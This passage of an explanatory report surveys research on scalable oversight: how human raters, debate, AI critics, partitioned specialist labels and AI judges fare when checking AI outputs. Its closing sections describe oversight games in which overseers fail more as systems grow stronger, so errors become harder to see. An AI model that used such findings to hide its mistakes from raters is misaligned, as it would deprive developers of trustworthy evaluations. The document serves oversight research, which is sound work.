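When a proof is written as code that a program can check, raters don't have to judge whether the argument is convincing. In lens-model terms, the program's verdict predicts almost perfectly whether the formal statement follows, so a rater's consistency and cue weights no longer matter. A proof without such code still needs a reader who can follow the argument and would notice a wrong sign.

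Even when a proof is written in code, someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but the formal statement is written with "by at most two". Every prime paired with itself now qualifies, so the program will accept a trivial proof of the wrong theorem. People also have to judge whether a result is new, interesting and well explained. Most rating tasks, such as judging advice about back pain, have no criterion that anyone could write as a formula, so a proof assistant can't check them.

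### Steadier ratings

Adding raters is the simplest way to reduce inconsistency, but it helps less when raters make the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 crowd workers checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual workers matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, and the majority of the five or six people who rated each sentence matched them 80.6% of the time. If every worker had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence and made independent errors, a majority of five would be right on about 90% of sentences. The errors must therefore have clustered on the same sentences. When a sentence misleads most raters, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

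A rubric is meant to give raters a common standard, but they may not apply it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The rules for a valid figure appeared at the bottom of every screen. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of figures that broke a rule. A rubric can also be wrong, in which case raters who follow it become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

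Splitting a question into smaller ones can help raters who would otherwise rely too much on an AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 items about which an AI model had low confidence. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. People who answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same over-reliance.

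Splitting a question does not guarantee a better answer, though. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had an AI model break answers to specialist questions into single facts, checked each fact by web search and asked the model for a final verdict. This worked no better than asking a model the question directly. Decomposition also misses any consideration that nobody thought to list.

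### Teaching raters which features matter

In laboratory studies, telling people the true weights of the cues improved their judgments more than telling them the right answers. There is much less evidence from rating work. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of workers for about a year. The workers did more writing than rating. They created conversations with a chatbot that answered from retrieved passages, corrected its replies and marked which passages were relevant.

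Seven of them were the researchers' colleagues at IBM and could message or meet them directly. Another 40 worked for an outside company, and an intermediary passed on all their feedback. After a pilot, the researchers told both groups that their conversations were too easy, and asked for questions that needed more varied passages and that the chatbot would answer badly.

| Average per conversation | IBM, pilot | IBM, main task | Outside, pilot | Outside, main task |
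|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Replies corrected | 1.5 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 7.3 |

Both groups moved in the requested direction, and the group with direct feedback moved much further. Reviewers later accepted 87% of the IBM group's conversations and 69% of the outside group's, even after the outside company had rejected 309 of its first 800.

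The groups were not randomised, and they differed in more than feedback. IBM paid its workers by the hour, while the outside workers were paid only for accepted conversations. Most of the IBM group had at least five years' experience, compared with under three for most of the outside workers who answered a survey. The reviewers also came from the IBM group. The measures in the table count the features that the researchers had asked for, so they suggest that people can learn to produce a feature once someone names it. Raters might respond equally well if a company told them to reward headings, so the result is encouraging only if the named feature is the right one.

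### Help from the AI that raters are checking

An AI assistant can find sources, explain technical terms or point out flaws, so in principle it could improve any part of the lens. Its own verdict also becomes a new cue. Raters who copy that verdict are only as accurate as the assistant, so they add nothing to the check.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model did better on hard multiple-choice questions than either the model alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues tested in two experiments whether such gains would still occur when the people knew little about the subject.

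In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, had guessed exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's guess.

People did much worse than their average when the model was wrong, answering only 72 of those 192 questions correctly (38%). That implies they got about 82% of the rest right. Recchia and colleagues did not calculate a lens-model achievement, but these counts give a correlation of about 0.2 between siding with the model's guess and that guess being right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed that it contradicted itself,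 worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work on a model that was wrong without contradicting itself.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not detectably better (73% against 69%), but they did better on the questions the model had guessed wrong. This finding is exploratory, but it is the most hopeful result in the paper because those are the questions where a human check is useful.

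The second experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer, again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. That group got 73% right and the other group 74%, so neither did better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. Among the first 67 participants, those with the suggestions did slightly but significantly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

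After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, although they had access to the evidence. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which people who find support for any one of the AI's claims become surer of its conclusion.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, and two scored below 60%. The standard deviation of scores was 12 percentage points in this group but only 4 among people who saw the AI's answer without the suggestions. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but seeing the AI's answers may have pulled the scores of both good and bad judges towards the AI's own score. A developer who measured only agreement could mistake this effect for an improvement.

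Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average than people who answered wrongly (4.5 versus 5.6 in the original data, and 3.6 versus 5.8 in a replication). Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. In this way, a person and a model that know different facts can do better together than either can alone, even if the person can't spot a bad argument. This advantage would shrink as models learn the facts that people contribute.

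The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened, because harder questions could also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern didn't appear in the reading-comprehension questions, where people with the model had also done better than the model alone, so the explanation covers only part of the original result.

### Debate and AI critics

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises mixed results from earlier experiments. Short debates did not help people answer reading questions in 2022. Debate did help in experiments in 2023 and 2024 where the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in 2024 without a hidden text,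 debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. In lens-model terms, the successful debates seem to have worked largely by giving the judge missing evidence.

The choice of comparison also favoured debate. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, the single adviser in these experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was no better than chance. The real systems that raters check are usually right far more often. A harder comparison would use an adviser that argues for whichever answer it prefers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten that arrangement with human judges and a leading model as the adviser.

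Carro and colleagues ran the newest trial, with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it ($p = 0.028$). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate therefore led some mistaken judges to change their minds, but it did not make the judges reliable. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give a 95% interval around 57.6% of about 47% to 68%. That range includes 50%, the score expected from guessing. The debate group also started with a lower score than the other group, and their final scores are too close to tell apart. When judges were asked about a related point after the debate, the gain was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

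Weighted voting among judges gave the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among judges was riskier. In panels of similar judges, a minority that started with the right answer gave it up more often than a mistaken minority adopted it, though the reverse was true in diverse panels. A developer who uses panels should therefore record each judge's vote before the discussion starts.

AI critics, which point out possible flaws, have a similar history. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also reported flaws that didn't exist. Jain and colleagues add that in the 2024 work, OpenAI's CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

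### Showing evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues had more success when they separated the assistant's evidence from its opinion. They built an AI rater that searched the web and judged each sentence, then sent people only the 280 sentences it was least confident about.

| Who rated | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of people alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
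| AI, with people on the uncertain ones | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with search evidence for the people | 91.3% | about 85% |

The last figure, which is not in the paper, follows from the other percentages if the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences stayed the same.

The team tested ten forms of assistance. When people saw the AI's label, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This seems to improve the evidence while leaving the rater to weigh it. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. The gain also depended on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its mistakes, because people never saw the sentences on which it was confidently wrong.

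Many companies instead show raters a suggested label to approve or correct. In Beck and colleagues' emissions task, raters were told that an AI had produced every figure, but the researchers had written the suggestions and planted the errors themselves. Asking raters to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion made them reject fewer. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of raters had no clear effect.

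People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so its results cannot separate errors missed because of the suggestion from errors missed because the table was hard to read. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between raters overstates label quality when they have seen the same suggestion.

### Dividing a question among specialists

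On some questions, no single specialist can confirm the right answer, but each can rule out some wrong answers. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such statements to measure an AI system's accuracy.

Each question has $K$ options, and each option belongs to a different field. The developer picks an option at random and asks the specialist in that field whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the developer records the option as ruled out. Let $q$ be the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out option. A wrong answer will often avoid it too, so $q$ overstates accuracy. The corrected estimate is

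$$\hat A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options and a $q$ of 90%, the AI's accuracy is 70%.

Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so the developer needs $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many labels for the same precision, where $K$ is the number of options and $A$ is the accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many for four options and an accuracy of 70%. It is 71 times as many for 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, which is roughly the situation in one of Yin and colleagues' financial tests. On most tests in their experiments, estimates that combined these labels with a few full answers came close to the accuracy measured with all the answers. The labels were also good enough to guide an automated search for better AI workflows.

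However, Yin and colleagues generated the labels from known answers instead of asking specialists, so the labels contained no errors. Real specialists would make some, and the formula magnifies them. If one in 20 of the ruled-out options were in fact correct, the system with 70% accuracy would appear to score 61%. The method also needs a list of options that divides neatly by field, which excludes questions that depend on how the fields interact.

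### Handing the rating to AI judges

AI judges can apply a rubric thousands of times without tiring, but some are consistently wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each with the same rubric. One gave identical scores all three times on 97% of answers and the other on 92%, but their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.28 and 0.34.

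The repeats were so close that random error can't explain the low correlations, so the models must have used different cues or weights from the people. Their ratings were also too high, by 23 and 10 points on a 100-point scale. The criterion here was human opinion, and the nine people agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.97. The answers came from a very weak model, so many may have been obviously bad.

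Other AI judges give inconsistent verdicts when asked the same question again. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, asked three larger open models, three times each, whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. Taking the majority verdict of the three runs cancelled some of the random errors and raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. Switching off random sampling makes a model give the same verdict every time but doesn't remove its errors, and it left accuracy slightly lower than that of the average single run.

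If an AI judge uses the wrong weights, a developer can estimate and correct them. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an AI judge's score as the human preference plus an adjustment for features such as length. They estimate the adjustment from a small set of human labels and subtract it, which brings the AI's scores closer to people's. But if the people give length too much weight, the correction can reintroduce that error into the AI's scores.

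AI judges don't reliably benefit from debate either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Better judges are now available and may do better with debate, but consistent ratings wouldn't show that they do. A developer would still need to check their ratings against a criterion.

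### Failures without a known remedy

If the correct rating depends on something that hasn't happened yet, no tool or panel can supply that fact. Raters also can't wait for the outcome when the rating is needed first, as when a developer is deciding whether to release a system that might cause a catastrophe.

When raters all give features the same wrong weights, the error is just as hard to correct if nobody has a criterion to check the ratings against. Training can correct raters only if the trainer knows which features matter, and a majority vote or an AI judge fitted to human labels will reproduce the shared mistake. On fuzzy research questions, experts may also be systematically wrong, so there may be no better-informed group to ask.

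Omissions are only partly fixable. A rubric covers the omissions its writer foresaw, and a critic may raise others, but a rater who has never thought of a factor cannot tell whether the critic's list is complete. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried to direct people's attention in this way with research suggestions, but the suggestions did not help.

There is also no permanent way to stop raters from losing accuracy as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate did best at a fixed gap in skill between overseer and system, but success rates in all four games fell as the system grew stronger. A developer can keep retesting raters on the latest model as long as someone can establish the right answers. After that, a rise in approval could mean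 that the model has improved or that its errors have become harder to see, and the developer cannot tell which from the ratings.
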